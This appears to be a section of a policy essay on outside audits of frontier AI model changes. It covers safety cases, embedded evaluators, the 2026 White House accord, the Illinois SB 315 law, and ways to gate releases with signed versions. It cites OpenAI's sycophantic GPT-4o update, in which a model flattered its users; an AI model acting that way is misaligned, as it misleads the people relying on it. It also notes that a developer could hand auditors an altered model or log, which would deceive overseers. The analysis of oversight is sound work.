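AI audits are easier to repeat than pollution audits. An operator can store the exact version of a model that an auditor tested, and a second auditor can run the same tests on it, whereas a factory's emissions may change between visits. But nobody has a limit for sycophancy or deception as clear as the numerical legal limit for particles, so two honest auditors may disagree, and a dishonest one can more easily present a favourable verdict as a matter of judgement.

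### Outside checks in late 2026

Several arrangements announced in 2026 give outsiders a larger part in checking leading AI models. They differ in who can stop a change.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The title of OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, applies the idea to training, which comes before deployment. For a correction to a model's weights, that could mean making the argument before the new version exists. A safety case requires the developer to state its claims and evidence, so an outsider can look for weak steps in the argument. The check is still internal if OpenAI judges its own case. A safety case gives an outsider power over the change only if work cannot proceed until the outsider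 accepts it.

Also in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies call these evaluators "embedded", but IEEE uses that word for checkers who work for the developer. The companies' evaluators are closer to the integrated form, provided that they choose their own tests and don't depend on the company for their budget.

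An evaluator inside the company can see a change before release, which an annual auditor usually cannot. But companies pledge this access voluntarily, and they still decide what to release. If such evaluators had been at OpenAI in April 2025, they could have said, as the testers did, that the new GPT-4o seemed off, but OpenAI could still have released it.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that released a model against its auditor's advice would not break any law. The board committee might be more useful for stopping a change, since a board can overrule executives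 who want a release, although the committee's members are still part of the company.

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws on transparency. Advocates had pushed for audits in those laws without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

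The Illinois law applies to large developers of the most advanced models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists annual revenue above $500 million as one condition. These developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

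LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and reports, and on storing and publishing the results. The summary mentions no power to block a release. MultiState says that only the state attorney general enforces the law, while McDermott also names the state's emergency management agency. As in Gujarat, a public authority would have to act on the auditor's reports.

An annual audit comes too late for most corrections. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an auditor might have examined all five only after users had them. The law requires a transparency report before a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but the developer writes that report. The law also mainly covers the most severe dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users would probably fall outside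 the audit.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must "retain", or hire, the auditor. The law requires the auditor to be independent, and publication could make a lenient auditor easier to spot. But Gujarat's auditors missed most violations when the parties they audited hired them. The state could reduce the risk of missed violations by assigning auditors itself, collecting the fees in a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

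A company could build its software so that an outsider can stop a change. The outsider would sign the digital fingerprint of each version it approved, and the installation program would not install any version without a signature. The company would have to give up its ability to turn the check off, and the outsider would then share the blame if a useful correction arrived late.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and expertise

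An outside check costs money, and a developer may make hundreds of small corrections in the time an outsider needs to examine one. The usual solution is to match the check to the possible damage. NASA reserves its programme for expensive or dangerous projects, and Illinois exempts smaller companies. For critical software, the US National Academies advise widening the check, whatever it costs, when an undiscovered error would be expensive, especially if the change is large and deadlines are critical.

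That reply doesn't cover frequent small changes, some of which turn out to matter. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that no release is really small. An outsider could audit the gate instead of each correction. They would submit known faults, as an operator can do to test human reviewers, and check a random sample of past decisions. The cost would then depend on the sample size, not the number of changes.

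Delay is a more serious objection when a correction repairs a fault that is already hurting people. For example, if OpenAI had waited for an outside review before making its late-night change to the system prompt, the sycophantic model would have stayed in use for longer. A sensible rule would let the developer return to an approved version at once and have any new emergency change reviewed afterwards. The rule would need a narrow definition of an emergency, since a company with a deadline can present many changes as urgent. The National Academies warn that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks just when they should be expanding them.

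Outside control also doesn't have to be slow. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer and the agency settle the methods and pass marks before the first change, and after that the manufacturer can make changes as fast as it can test them. An outside organisation could run a hidden audit of the airline agent, like the one Guo and colleagues built, and return a verdict within minutes.

Developers have good reasons to keep their weights, training methods and security weaknesses secret, and every extra person with access could leak them. But a developer can show something to an auditor without publishing it. The FDA reviews the full change plan, while the public summary can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Illinois law also has separate rules for access and publication.

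The need to keep the weights secret complicates the choice of where to run the tests. If the evaluator works on the developer's computers, the developer keeps the weights but also controls the equipment, and could in principle supply a different version of the model or an altered log. If the evaluator takes a copy, it controls the test but has to protect the weights. One compromise is for the evaluator to work on the developer's computers but record the model's fingerprints, bring its own test program and keep its own log.

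The last objection is that outsiders know less about the system than the people who built it. IEEE acknowledges that the main benefit of an internal check is that it can use staff who already know the software. MultiState points out that delaying the Illinois audits until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to train auditors and build tools. The integrated form is another answer, because outsiders who work beside the developers learn the system quickly. They may also pick up the developers' assumptions, which is why IEEE rates their technical independence only conditional.

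The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke, and some reported it accurately once the factory was no longer their paying client, so more expertise would not have prevented their lenient reports. A technically well-trained auditor of AI systems could be just as lenient if its next contract depended on the developer's goodwill.
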